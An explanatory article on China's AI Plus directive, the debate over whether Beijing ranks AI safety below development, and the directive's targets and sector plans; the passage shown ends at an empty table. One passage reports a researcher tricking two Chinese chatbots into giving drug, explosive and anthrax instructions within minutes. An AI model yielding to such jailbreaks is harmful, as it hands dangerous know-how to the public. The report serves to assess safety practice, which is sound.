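# China's AI Plus initiative and the case that Beijing puts AI development before safety

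## The claim that China overtook the West on AI safety

AI Plus (also written AI+) is the Chinese government's policy of building artificial intelligence into industry, science, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in an August 2025 directive with numerical targets for 2027 and 2030. The policy is mostly about spreading AI into everyday use across the economy, and less about inventing or advancing the technology.

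In the months around that directive, several researchers and campaigners praised China, arguing that its leaders had begun to take the dangers of AI seriously just as American leaders stopped talking about them. Sceptics point to AI Plus and argue that a government that wants AI nearly everywhere within a few years is putting development before safety. Both sides can cite real documents. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the Chinese word for safety and the English verb "emphasise" in quite different senses.

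### Who makes the claim

The reversal claim, in the strongest form its supporters' evidence allows, is that China now puts more emphasis on AI safety than the West does. Supporters note that since 2024 Chinese leaders have raised AI risk at high-level Party meetings, written it into emergency planning, required developers to assess products before release and called for international rules. Over the same period, the American government has removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute and urged other countries to regulate less. The claim reverses an older assumption in Washington that China would cut corners and America would have to keep up.

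*China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an op-ed Brian Tse published in Time in August 2025, disputes the assumption that China neglects AI safety. Tse founded and runs Concordia AI, a Chinese research firm that works on AI safety. He pointed out that in April 2025 President Xi Jinping warned of unprecedented risks from AI at a study session he chaired of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. China's national emergency plan now lists AI safety beside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators require safety assessments of generative AI before release, and had recently taken more than 3,500 non-compliant products off the market. By Tse's count, Chinese authorities issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years together, and the number of Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced models more than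 doubled within a year. Tse's firm hosts safety forums in China and works with a leading Chinese laboratory, so he is well informed but also has a stake in the question.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, collected the official statements in a July 2026 memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The memo's twelve entries include Xi's warning that month about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. They also include his agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and a 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that humans must keep the ability to press a stop button. The last four entries quote or describe scholars, among them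 Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

The memo only partly supports the claim that China overtook the West on AI safety. MIRI compiled it to show that Chinese officials are willing to talk about global rules, and did not compare China with Western governments. The United States also signed one of the documents listed, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Nearly every entry is a speech, a signature or a proposal.

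Other writers come closer to a direct comparison. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Gregory Kulacki (2025) judged that China's top officials appear more concerned about governing AI than American politicians do. Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, drew on a meeting in Tokyo with Chinese experts, and the worry he described was about social, cultural and political disruption. Late in 2025, Nature ran an op-ed titled "China is leading the world in AI governance". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks as Americans do.

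These claims differ. Clark claims that the two countries share a concern, which doesn't mean one has overtaken the other. Kulacki's comparison is about social disruption and has little bearing on machines that escape control. Tse and Kulacki both compare China with Washington, so "the West" in the reversal claim mostly means the United States.

### What happened in 2025

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance spoke at a summit in Paris, the successor to the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. He opened by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he then argues that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it takes off. His long complaints about European Union rules on online content and data protection show that Western governments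 did not all move together.

Three days later, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, promised that its work "won't change". A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk could fairly call this a narrowing towards safety, despite the new name.

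The American renaming went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the department also told it to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to assess the AI systems of adversaries. In an opinion article a month later, Paulo Carvao (2025) read the new name as a real change of priorities, from reducing long-term risk to speed and competitiveness. The centre's tasks partly support his reading, because it continues to test models but now also has a mission to promote the industry it tests.

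The World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event, ran in Shanghai from 26 to 28 July 2025. Press coverage such as Hürriyet Daily News' *'Marathon at F1 speed'* (2025) described China as presenting itself as an alternative to the United States. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) gives the fullest account of the safety programme. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked leader, opened the conference and called for a global consensus on balancing development with safety. The organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with thirteen proposals, including shared platforms for safety testing and a system for exchanging information about threats. For the first time, one of the conference's flagship sessions was explicitly about safety. At that session, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological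 or nuclear weapons.

AI safety had a better slot and more famous speakers at the conference than the year before, but hardly more forums. By Concordia AI's own count, 16 of the more than one hundred smaller forums were on AI safety and governance, up from 15. Concordia AI also noted that the Action Plan was published under the conference's name, with no indication of which government body would carry it out. Four weeks after the conference closed, the State Council published the AI Plus directive and named the bodies that would implement it.

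### The sceptics' first reply

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, wrote two critical replies. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published days after the Shanghai conference, he disagreed with Clark, arguing that Chinese officials use the vocabulary of safety for a system whose first purpose is political control. In a later reply to the Nature op-ed, he described taking about five minutes to trick two leading Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, into giving instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that breaking the safeguards of some models it tested took as long as seven hours.

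The comparison is loose, because the British models were anonymous and Colville's test was informal, and it measures companies' work, not leaders' intentions. Still, it is evidence against the idea that heavy regulation has made Chinese models hard to misuse. Colville also cited the State Council's target of 70 per cent AI "penetration" within two years as a sign that growth would take priority over safety whenever they conflict. He stretched the target somewhat by applying it to the whole economy and society, since the directive's figure covers new smart devices and AI agents (systems that use software or devices to carry out tasks in several steps). He concluded that readers should expect Beijing's priorities to match the China Media Project's version, "China first, not safety first".

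*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article by three researchers in AI Frontiers, reached a milder verdict. It credited Chinese institutions with real progress in testing advanced models but concluded that frontier safety ranks below development and growth in both domestic and foreign policy. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper from that June had similarly found that leaders have signalled concern but that their immediate priority is innovation for the sake of growth.

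### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It covers protection from accidents and from hostile acts, and in the second sense it extends to threats to Communist Party rule. Matt Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, a Carnegie Endowment article, wherever the context does not make clear which is meant.

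A standard that Chinese regulators released in March 2025 requires developers of generative AI to guard against 31 "main *anquan* risks". Colville reported that the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity. An English reader who saw the phrase translated as "main safety risks" might expect it to begin with dangerous instructions or self-harm. Ten of the seventeen companies that had signed a public AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard, and Colville inferred that the pledge uses *anquan* in the same political sense.

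That inference is too quick, because *anquan* does not always have a political meaning. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The official English version translates this as "oversight systems to ensure the safety" of AI. Sheehan's more literal translation is a system of "supervision and regulation", which sounds closer to law. He noted that the clause follows food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while the Party's concerns about AI-generated content appear in another section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though which threats remained unclear.

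So a Chinese official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean any of the following:

- Frontier risk, which is large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause or enable, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control.
- Harm from products in use. In late 2025 a test vehicle from Hello Auto, a new self-driving venture that planned 70,000 cars by 2027, ran over two pedestrians in a Hunan city.
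- Threats to political order. When Colville asked Chinese chatbots in English about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two of the three offered no programmes, only assurances about the government's work for ethnic minorities.

Tse's evidence is spread across these groups. The growth in technical papers concerns frontier risk. The emergency plan probably covers many kinds of large public danger. The assessments before release belong largely to the other two groups. Sheehan found that regulators first required them for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. The 3,500 withdrawn products could belong to any group, depending on what was wrong with them.

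A 2026 column in the Jewish World Review, drawing on Concordia AI's annual report, described how, as agents spread, Chinese concern was shifting from what AI systems can say to what they can do. It also reported that the monthly number of frontier safety papers grew by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

"Controllable" (可控), another common term in Chinese AI policy, also has a range of meanings. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, explained in DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 Shanghai conference that control can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

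### Four ways to emphasise safety

A government or industry can show concern for AI safety through its leaders' statements, legal requirements, funding and staffing, and the practices of AI developers. The claim that China overtook the West is supported mostly by leaders' statements. Since 2023 Chinese leaders have talked about human control of AI more often and more plainly, while in 2025 American leaders talked about it much less.

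The law is harder to judge. China has many binding rules on AI, but Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed in DigiChina in July 2026 that they focus on applications and place only modest requirements on the underlying models. A country can therefore regulate chatbots strictly while leaving the risks of frontier models mostly to voluntary measures.

In 2025 China's AI safety institute had less money and fewer staff than its American and British counterparts. The American and British institutes began as new bodies inside government. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing institutions, and in October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers. Sheehan noted in 2024 that Chinese safety research came mainly from universities, and that China's leading AI companies published little of it compared with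 their American rivals.

What officials say about AI risk and how strictly they regulate AI can also move in opposite directions. In a July 2025 paper, the Carnegie Endowment divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into alternating periods of loosening and restriction. It placed a "Catch-Up Era" between 2022 and early 2025, when officials relaxed controls to revive the economy. Sheehan saw worry about catastrophic risk spread from scientists to officials in almost exactly the same years. The reverse was partly true in Washington in 2025, where officials dismissed safety concerns in speeches but a testing mandate stayed in place. AI Plus is mainly evidence of what the Chinese state orders and funds, and other evidence is needed to show what Chinese laboratories do with their most capable models.

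### The Chinese bodies involved

Several arms of the Chinese state share the work on AI, and Sheehan found them competing for the lead in governing it.

- The Politburo, with 24 members, sits at the top of the Communist Party, and ministries take their political direction from it.
- The State Council is the cabinet, which Premier Li heads; it issued the AI Plus directive.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and coordinates AI Plus. One of its officials also told the 2025 Shanghai conference that CnAISDA has the government's support.
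- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees manufacturing, telecommunications and the software industry.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, and companies must file a model with it before they can legally launch it in China.
- CnAISDA represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. MIRI dates its founding to June 2025, but Concordia AI and AI Frontiers both place its launch in February, alongside the Paris summit where Vance spoke.

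## What the August 2025 directive orders

### From "Internet Plus" to Document No. 11

The "Plus" in the policy's name comes from "Internet Plus", a campaign the Chinese government launched in 2015 to encourage restaurants, nail salons, drivers and local government offices to move onto online platforms. Sheehan explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that officials kept the formula, so "AI plus manufacturing" means building AI into factories and "AI plus healthcare" means building it into the health system. He reports that, according to some Chinese experts, Internet Plus connected businesses to information, while AI Plus should add something like understanding and so change how the businesses work.

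Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, describes how such campaigns work. Beijing announces what it wants, local governments and private investors supply the rest, many projects fail, and enough succeed for the economy to grow. The United States Studies Centre, a research centre at the University of Sydney, traces AI Plus to one such campaign, the 2017 national AI plan, in which Beijing set out to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sheehan watched local officials respond to that plan. A district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software for tracking people on security cameras, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. He considers many of the projects wasteful but thinks the campaign sped up the industry overall.

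The government first used the phrase "AI Plus" in its March 2024 work report, the premier's annual statement of plans to the legislature. The policy consultancy Trivium China's brief *The AI Plus initiative* and a research report by the state broadcaster China Media Group also date the phrase to that year. Singer dates the launch to the Central Economic Work Conference of December 2024, where the leadership set economic priorities for the coming year. His date probably marks when the phrase became a priority. The government repeated the phrase in the 2025 work report, still without fully explaining what it covered. When the directive appeared in August, Trivium summed up its coverage as "pretty much everything".

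SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, says the directive was approved on 31 July 2025, three days after the Shanghai conference closed. The directive is dated 21 August, and the government published it on 26 August. Its wording has since carried over into other plans. China Electronics News, a Chinese trade paper, found that the 2026 work report calls for new smart devices and agents to spread faster. MERICS, the German institute where Arcesati works, expected the directive to set the tone for AI policy in the five-year plan that runs to 2030.

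### What an "Opinions" document can do

The directive's full title begins "Opinions of the State Council". In Chinese government, Opinions (意见) are a type of official document, not views that the reader may take or leave. This one belongs to a numbered series whose name Xiong's *The AI Mandate* translates as "State Council Dispatch". The State Council (2025) addressed it to all provincial governments and to its own ministries and commissions, and did not list companies or private citizens as recipients.

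An Opinions document gives policy direction but lacks the force of law. The State Council attached no penalties or budget to this one and set no deadlines for ministries. It named only the NDRC, which must coordinate the work. In item 13 it told ministries to move ahead with AI legislation, which implies that binding rules would come separately.

Sheehan compares such texts to American executive orders, but says they are vaguer and can also influence venture capitalists, university presidents and parents choosing a subject for their child. He describes the process as "call-and-response". The leadership signals that a technology matters, and officials who act on it can expect better performance reviews and faster promotion. Lower bodies then write their own versions, as MIIT and seven other central bodies did in the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).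 Sheehan ranks the directive below the 2017 plan and the 2023 regulation on generative AI, but above the many other AI rules and standards of the past eight years.

This legal status affects both sides of the argument over AI Plus, because it is not illegal to miss the 2027 target or for a developer to ignore the safety provisions in item 14. The effect of each clause depends on how lower-level officials respond to it, and Sheehan's account suggests they respond most eagerly to whatever earns them promotion.

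### What the 70 per cent measures

The State Council set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035, but gave a numerical target only for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents. That rate should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. AI should also be deeply integrated with six fields by 2027, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a stage that the State Council calls the intelligent economy and smart society.

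The standard English translation, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), differs slightly from the Chinese on this point. The wording in the original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is closer to "the penetration rate of applications such as new-generation smart devices and agents". CSET left out "applications such as". It also translated the same Chinese term (普及率) as "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, so a reader of the English alone might think that the measure changes.

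Elsewhere in the directive, the State Council lists the devices it has in mind: connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home equipment and wearables. It does not say what the percentage is a share of, and the United States Studies Centre found no guidance on how anyone would measure penetration. If statisticians counted AI phones as a share of new phones sold, ordinary replacement could carry the rate past 70 per cent even if few owners ever used the AI functions. If they counted the people who regularly let an agent carry out tasks for them, the target would be far harder to reach. A 70 per cent target for household robots would be unrealistic.

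Several accounts have filled the gap with a denominator of their own.

- Singer's headline has China integrating AI into 90 per cent of its economy, and his text refers to 90 per cent of "wide swaths" of it. The State Council's figure is not a share of output, firms or industries.
- Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* applies the 70 per cent to the population and concludes that nearly one billion people would be using AI regularly within two years. That is simply 70 per cent of about 1.41 billion, and the directive contains no such number.
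- Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025) shortens the target to the penetration rate of "AI technology". Beijing Review is a Chinese state magazine, so foreign reporters cannot take all the blame for the confusion.

Colville's version, which applied the figure to the whole economy and society, is one of these. A December article in China Electronics News (2025) kept closer to the original. It gave connected cars, AI phones and smart home equipment as examples and called passing 70 per cent by 2027 an optimistic estimate.

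The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), a five-year AI plan issued at the end of July 2026, eleven months after the directive, includes the 90 per cent goal for 2030 among its thirteen indicators. It gives 2025 figures for the city's AI companies (392) and computing capacity, but only a dash for the penetration rate. The plan classes the rate as "expected" (预期性), like ten other goals. The only two "binding" (约束性) goals concern content: illegal information may make up no more than 5 per cent of training data, and at least 90 per cent of what models generate must pass inspection. The plan also promises a system for monitoring key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements. Although Chongqing, one of China's largest cities, still had no 2025 figure to start from, it had already promised in the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*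 (2025) to pass 70 per cent a year ahead of the national date and 80 per cent by 2027.

In 2026 MIIT, the commerce ministry, the market regulator and other departments launched a series of national standards that define AI devices, grade them and specify how to test them, China Electronics News reported. Standards of this kind can determine which phones count as AI phones, but not whether the rate is a share of phones, households or people.

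The target is much less dramatic than AI in 90 per cent of the economy, and phone upgrades alone could account for a good part of it. Including agents still matters for safety, because an agent's mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them.

### The six fields

Most of the text is a list of things for ministries and provinces to promote, arranged in six fields.

- In science and technology, research bodies should build large models for scientific work and open, shared datasets. The same field contains an order to study how AI affects human judgement and ethics.
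- Industry covers factories, farms and services. Manufacturers should use AI at every stage from design and pilot testing to production and operation, and the State Council also wants agricultural drones and AI-driven crop breeding.
- For consumption, the main order is to develop the new smart devices that the 70 per cent target covers. Companies should also develop apps for companionship.
- The welfare field, which CSET translates as "people's livelihoods", includes AI tutors and a health assistant that everyone can use.
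- In governance, officials should bring AI into public tendering, policing, disaster relief and the handling of information online.
- Under global cooperation, China should help developing countries build up their AI capabilities, push for open-source technology and support the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

Sheehan warns that such documents are "strange and overwhelming" to anyone who reads them literally, since they typically list hundreds of things that might help. The verbs are mostly "promote", "support", "explore" and "encourage", which let provinces choose what suits them. The State Council told local governments to adapt the work to local conditions.

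Sheehan also noticed how little space the State Council gave to advancing the frontier of AI. It did not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and focused on what roughly today's systems can do for the economy. Some analysts, including Julian Gewirtz, have asked whether this public emphasis on applications hides a real effort to build AGI. Sheehan does not rule that out, but he argues that the directive will steer China's scarce money, chips and talent towards applications for some years, and that this choice probably shows what the Party wants most.

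### Eight supporting measures

The next part of the directive, items 7 to 14, is about what the six fields need in order to work.

| Item | Subject | Examples of what the State Council ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Models | Support several technical routes; set up systems for assessing what models can do |
| 8 | Data | Adapt property and copyright rules; open up copyrighted material from publicly funded projects |
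| 9 | Computing power | Back domestic progress in AI chips; speed up work on very large computing clusters |
| 10 | Applications | Build national pilot bases; improve rules that tolerate trial and error |
| 11 | Open source | Encourage universities to count open-source work towards student credit |
| 12 | Talent | Teach AI at every level of schooling; support firms in using stock options to keep staff |
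| 13 | Policy and law | Provide public money; advance legislation; refine security assessment and filing |
| 14 | Safety and security | Build systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |

Items 7 and 9 qualify Sheehan's point a little. New model architectures and very large computing clusters help spread AI through factories, but laboratories also need them to train more capable models. The State Council says the assessments in item 7 are for the "effective iterative enhancement" of model capabilities, so they are tests for improving models rather than a safety measure, and they include no instruction to look for dangerous abilities.

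### The safety provisions

Item 14 is the only item devoted to safety, and it is two long sentences in Chinese. In the first, the State Council called for stronger safety in algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications, and for measures against the risks of opaque models, hallucination (confident false output) and algorithmic bias. It said AI applications should be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy". In the second, it called for systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, along with government guidance, industry self-discipline, and regulation that varies with the type and degree of risk.

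The three named risks are ordinary faults of AI products already on sale. They can do serious damage in a hospital or a bank, but none is a frontier risk. The sentence on emergency response could cover larger dangers, but the State Council did not say who should build the warning system, by when, or what would count as an emergency.

Item 14 also includes the phrase "inclusive and prudent", which Chinese officials generally use to mean a light touch with new industries. Under its 2026 plan, Chongqing's local government intends to apply "inclusive and prudent" supervision only to low-risk uses, and strict entry requirements and continuous supervision to high-risk ones. It will also explore observation and transition periods when regulating new AI technologies and businesses.

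The other provisions are scattered.

- Item 13 contains an order to "optimize" the systems under which developers submit AI products for security assessment and file them with the authorities. The verb leaves the direction open. A ministry could optimise a filing system by making it stricter or by making it quicker.
- In the governance field, officials should introduce AI into government work in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. This is the most cautious wording about deployment anywhere in the text, and it covers the state's own offices. Companies received no equivalent instruction.
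- Medical diagnosis, health management and health insurance get "in an orderly fashion", without "safe" or "steady".
- The last sentence on global cooperation commits China to respond with other countries to the risks of AI applications, and to keep AI development "safe, reliable, and controllable".
- "Security and controllability" is also the last of five general principles at the start of the directive, after planning, systematic deployment, policies suited to each sector, and openness.

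Translations of the employment clause differ. In CSET's English, ministries should "strengthen the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which makes AI the assessment tool. In the version Sheehan quotes, ministries should assess the risk that AI applications pose to jobs. The Chinese (人工智能应用就业风险评估) is a string of nouns without prepositions and permits either reading. But the sentence continues with instructions to steer resources towards areas that create jobs and to soften the impact on employment, which fits Sheehan's version better.

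Sheehan considers the sentence on unemployment one of the most significant in the directive, because he had seen no higher-level Chinese document address unemployment from AI directly. In his informal polls, Chinese policy scholars ranked unemployment low among AI risks until recently. Then taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, and he heard rumours that the NDRC had commissioned a major study of the problem. If he is right, the State Council used the directive to give a new order about an economic harm from AI.

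In Item 10, by contrast, the State Council asked ministries to refine the rules for "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications, without defining the terms. This probably means protecting people such as hospital directors and city officials from punishment when their pilot projects fail. That is a reasonable way to get cautious institutions to experiment, but its effect on safety depends on which errors the rules forgive. A city could excuse officials whose chatbot nobody used and still punish those whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, but the State Council left others to decide which failures to excuse. The text does not make faster rollout conditional on passing a safety test or specify when officials should stop a project.

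### Counting "accelerate" and *anquan*

One way to judge the directive's balance between development and safety is to count words, but the count has to use the Chinese original because the English translation doesn't match Chinese terms one for one. CSET's translators note that they rendered *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both, as they saw fit. Their phrase "public security management" translates an expression that does not contain *anquan*, and they used "accelerate" for more than one Chinese verb.

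In the Chinese text, 加快 ("accelerate") appears 22 times and *anquan* 12 times. Fourteen of the 22 are in the passages on the six fields, where the State Council wanted faster progress in crop breeding, factory software and companionship apps, among other things. The 12 uses of *anquan* fall into four groups.

| Meaning of *anquan* | Uses | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or security of AI itself | 5 | General principles; global cooperation; item 13; item 14 (twice) |
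| Public, workplace or national security, with AI as a tool | 5 | One passage in the governance field |
| A careful rollout | 1 | AI in government work |
| A secure supply of computing power | 1 | Item 9 |

The directive uses *anquan* (safety or security) 12 times, but fewer than half of those uses refer to AI safety. Five come from a single passage in which the State Council calls for AI to help with industrial accidents, disasters, policing and national security. The word for risk (风险) occurs eight times. Four of those uses refer to dangers that AI itself might create, and the others concern farming, online information and investors' finances.

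The count of 22 against 5 is not, however, a reliable measure of how much more Beijing cares about speed than safety. *Jiakuai* (加快) is a stock verb in Chinese official prose and attaches to almost anything, including safety work. Two of the 22 uses favour regulation, since the State Council wanted to accelerate the formation of an AI governance system in item 14 and the writing of technical standards in item 10. The comparison is also uneven because the verb fits every topic while the noun names only one. Frequency is a poor guide to force as well, since a single binding rule on dangerous models would matter more than a page of encouragement. A fair test would need a baseline, such as the same count in the 2017 plan or in a Western government's strategy for spreading AI.

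The directive does not use the term for loss of control (失控) or refer to biological weapons or attacks by AI systems. It uses "controllable" (可控) twice, both times in a general phrase that does not specify who controls what. These omissions show that the State Council did not use this document to address frontier risk, but they do not show that it had no policy on the matter, since AI safety also appears in the national emergency plan that Tse cited.

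## How the directive is carried out and what it has produced

### From the State Council to the cities

The directive has no budget or legal force, so its effects depend on lower-level plans, which the NDRC coordinates. Ministries write plans for the sectors they oversee, and provinces and cities write their own, sometimes with higher targets. *盘点31省AI政策* (2026), a press round-up by 财富在线 and not an official count, reports that all 31 provincial-level governments in mainland China had policies to support AI by July 2026.

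Local officials have reason to act even on a target nobody has defined. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, treats the 70 and 90 per cent figures as signals of where the central government expects Party officials and companies to put their effort. The more detailed roadmaps are in the sector and provincial plans.

Shanghai is a good example of how targets grow when local governments carry out national policy. *上海：到2028年智能製造系統集成產業規模達1000億元*, a report by the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通, covers the smart-manufacturing plan that the city issued in October 2026. By 2028 Shanghai wants more than 2,000 uses of AI in manufacturing, over 300 high-level AI agents and 8,000 humanoid robots in its factories. The national plan for manufacturing aims for 500 typical uses by 2027. The two counts probably aren't comparable, since national officials pick out model cases and Shanghai may count every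 use it can find. Still, Shanghai is competing for attention by setting a target four times the national figure.

### The manufacturing plan in full

MIIT, the CAC, the NDRC and five other central bodies completed the manufacturing plan on 25 December 2025, and MIIT posted it on its website on 7 January 2026. By 2027 they want:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, plus specialised models covering every industry
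- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI that have spread widely
- 1,000 benchmark firms for others to copy, and two or three companies with global influence

Officials can meet several of these goals through certification. MIIT can meet the target of 1,000 benchmark firms by publishing a list, whether or not AI has made those firms more productive. The ministries have promised indicators for monitoring how factories use AI, which could eventually give a better picture.

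The plan comes with two appendices. One goes through individual industries, from steel and cement to aircraft and clothing, and lists what AI could do in each. Steelmakers, for instance, should build models that monitor critical equipment in real time and adjust the production process as it runs. The other is a guide for a single firm, and it describes roughly this sequence:

1. Measure how digital the firm already is, using existing national standards.
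2. Choose where to use AI, starting with management and product design and moving on to production later.
3. Collect and label the firm's data, and rent computing power from the cloud before buying any.
4. Pick a model, using targets that the firm can measure. On a production line these include how often the system misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm.
5. Run the model on trial in real production, then review its accuracy, cost and security at regular intervals.

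Starting in the office is careful advice and reduces risk, because a model that gets a sales forecast wrong does less harm than one that misjudges the temperature of a furnace. But the ministries did not give safety as their reason for this order, and ordinary business caution would explain the guide just as well.

The plan gives agents more attention than most Chinese policies do, which CSET's introduction to its translation describes as the plan's most notable feature. The ministries want agents in machine tools and industrial robots, with more power to make and carry out decisions by themselves. They also want app stores for agents and common protocols that let agents from different makers work together. They called for a system that sorts agents into categories and grades, and said officials should "explore" ways to register agents, check their identities and limit what they can access.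 Those controls matter a good deal if a thousand agents are to run factory equipment, but the wording is weaker than for the app stores, which officials are told to support.

The safety provisions take up two of the plan's 21 main items and three of the 29 in the guide for firms. In the main text, the ministries ordered work on detecting deepfakes, protecting training data and spotting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Officials should write standards for grading AI systems, evaluating them and responding to emergencies in industry, as well as guidelines for reporting risks and sharing information about them along the supply chain. Local regulators may explore "flexible governance mechanisms".

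In the guide, the ministries encouraged firms to test their industrial models regularly for hallucination, accuracy and robustness. They said firms should filter a model's inputs and outputs to block malicious commands and keep abnormal outputs from reaching the production line. They also said firms should consider a supplier's security when choosing one.

All this is more specific than item 14 of the directive. A factory manager could act on it, and a shared system for reporting risks would be useful in any country. But the guide only encourages firms to run the regular tests, and it carries no penalties itself. All the numerical goals for 2027 concern output, while the goal for safety is to "comprehensively enhance" the capability to govern it. If Sheehan is right that officials respond to whatever earns promotion, they have a stronger incentive to deliver the 1,000 agents than to improve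 safety, which has no numerical target. Chongqing's five-year plan is a counterexample, since its only binding goals concern illegal content, but those goals cover the content models generate and have little to do with factories.

The risks the plan addresses are also mostly faults and attacks that could stop a production line. In the appendix on industries, the ministries asked biotechnology firms to use AI to find new metabolic pathways and design microbial strains. Similar tools could help someone design a dangerous organism. The ministries included no instruction about such misuse, although China's separate biosecurity law applies to such work.

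### Software, energy and education

Energy has its own AI Plus plan, and education has had one since April 2026. In September 2026, MIIT published one for software, an industry with revenue of 15.48 trillion yuan in 2025. The plan's targets for 2028 include bringing intelligent coding tools and development platforms to 20,000 software firms above the official size threshold and completing 100 projects to upgrade software firms. Officials should also build 100 benchmark applications of agents in key industries and support at least five open-source projects.

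Wang Weiwei, a deputy director of the MIIT department in charge of software, told reporters that programs were turning from tools that wait for commands into partners that understand what a user wants and complete the task alone. At the same event, Zhu Min, of an electronics industry research institute, explained that under the plan, engineers should make agents better at complex tasks and at working together, and connect them to companies' existing systems. There will be an app store for agents and a library of "skills", with a review before anything goes on sale. For factories, developers should build safe, reliable agents whose behaviour others can check.

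Wang also described the safety provisions. MIIT made safety one of the plan's tasks, to be rolled out alongside the others. Developers should use AI to find and prevent security flaws, and their products' behaviour should be controllable and traceable from start to finish. "Controllable" (可控) here plainly refers to what the software does. A record of an agent's actions is one of the more useful things a regulator could ask for, because investigators need it to find out what went wrong. The plan sets no numerical target for safety either, and the details will depend on standards that officials have yet to finish.

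### The Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets economic policy for 2026 to 2030. AI Plus is now part of the country's main planning cycle, so cities write it into their own five-year plans, as Chongqing did when it adopted the 90 per cent goal for 2030.

*China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth*, a report that month by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, found calls for "AI+" applications, large computing facilities and open-source projects across the new policy documents. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told CNA that the previous five-year plan had put more emphasis on technology for national security, while the new one put more on using technology to make money and improve whole supply chains. Her reading supports Sheehan's view that the leadership cares most about applications.

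The tools have changed less, and the government still relies mainly on research spending and on state-guided funds that steer capital into chosen industries. Chen Ling, who studies Chinese industrial policy at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that these tools work on the supply side, and that demand may not follow. This matters for AI Plus because its purpose is to get AI used. Officials can pay for data centres and demonstration projects, but they cannot easily make AI worthwhile for a small factory.

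### Who pays

In the manufacturing plan, MIIT and its partners named the National AI Industry Investment Fund as a way to draw in more "social capital". According to CSET's translators, this term in Chinese policy covers any money from outside the government budget, including investment by state-owned companies and state banks as well as private money.

The main subsidy for small firms is the voucher. A company rents computing power or pays to use a model, and the local government covers part of the bill. SMM (2026), a Chinese market-data firm, compared voucher terms in three places.

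| Place | Voucher | Terms |
|---|---|---|
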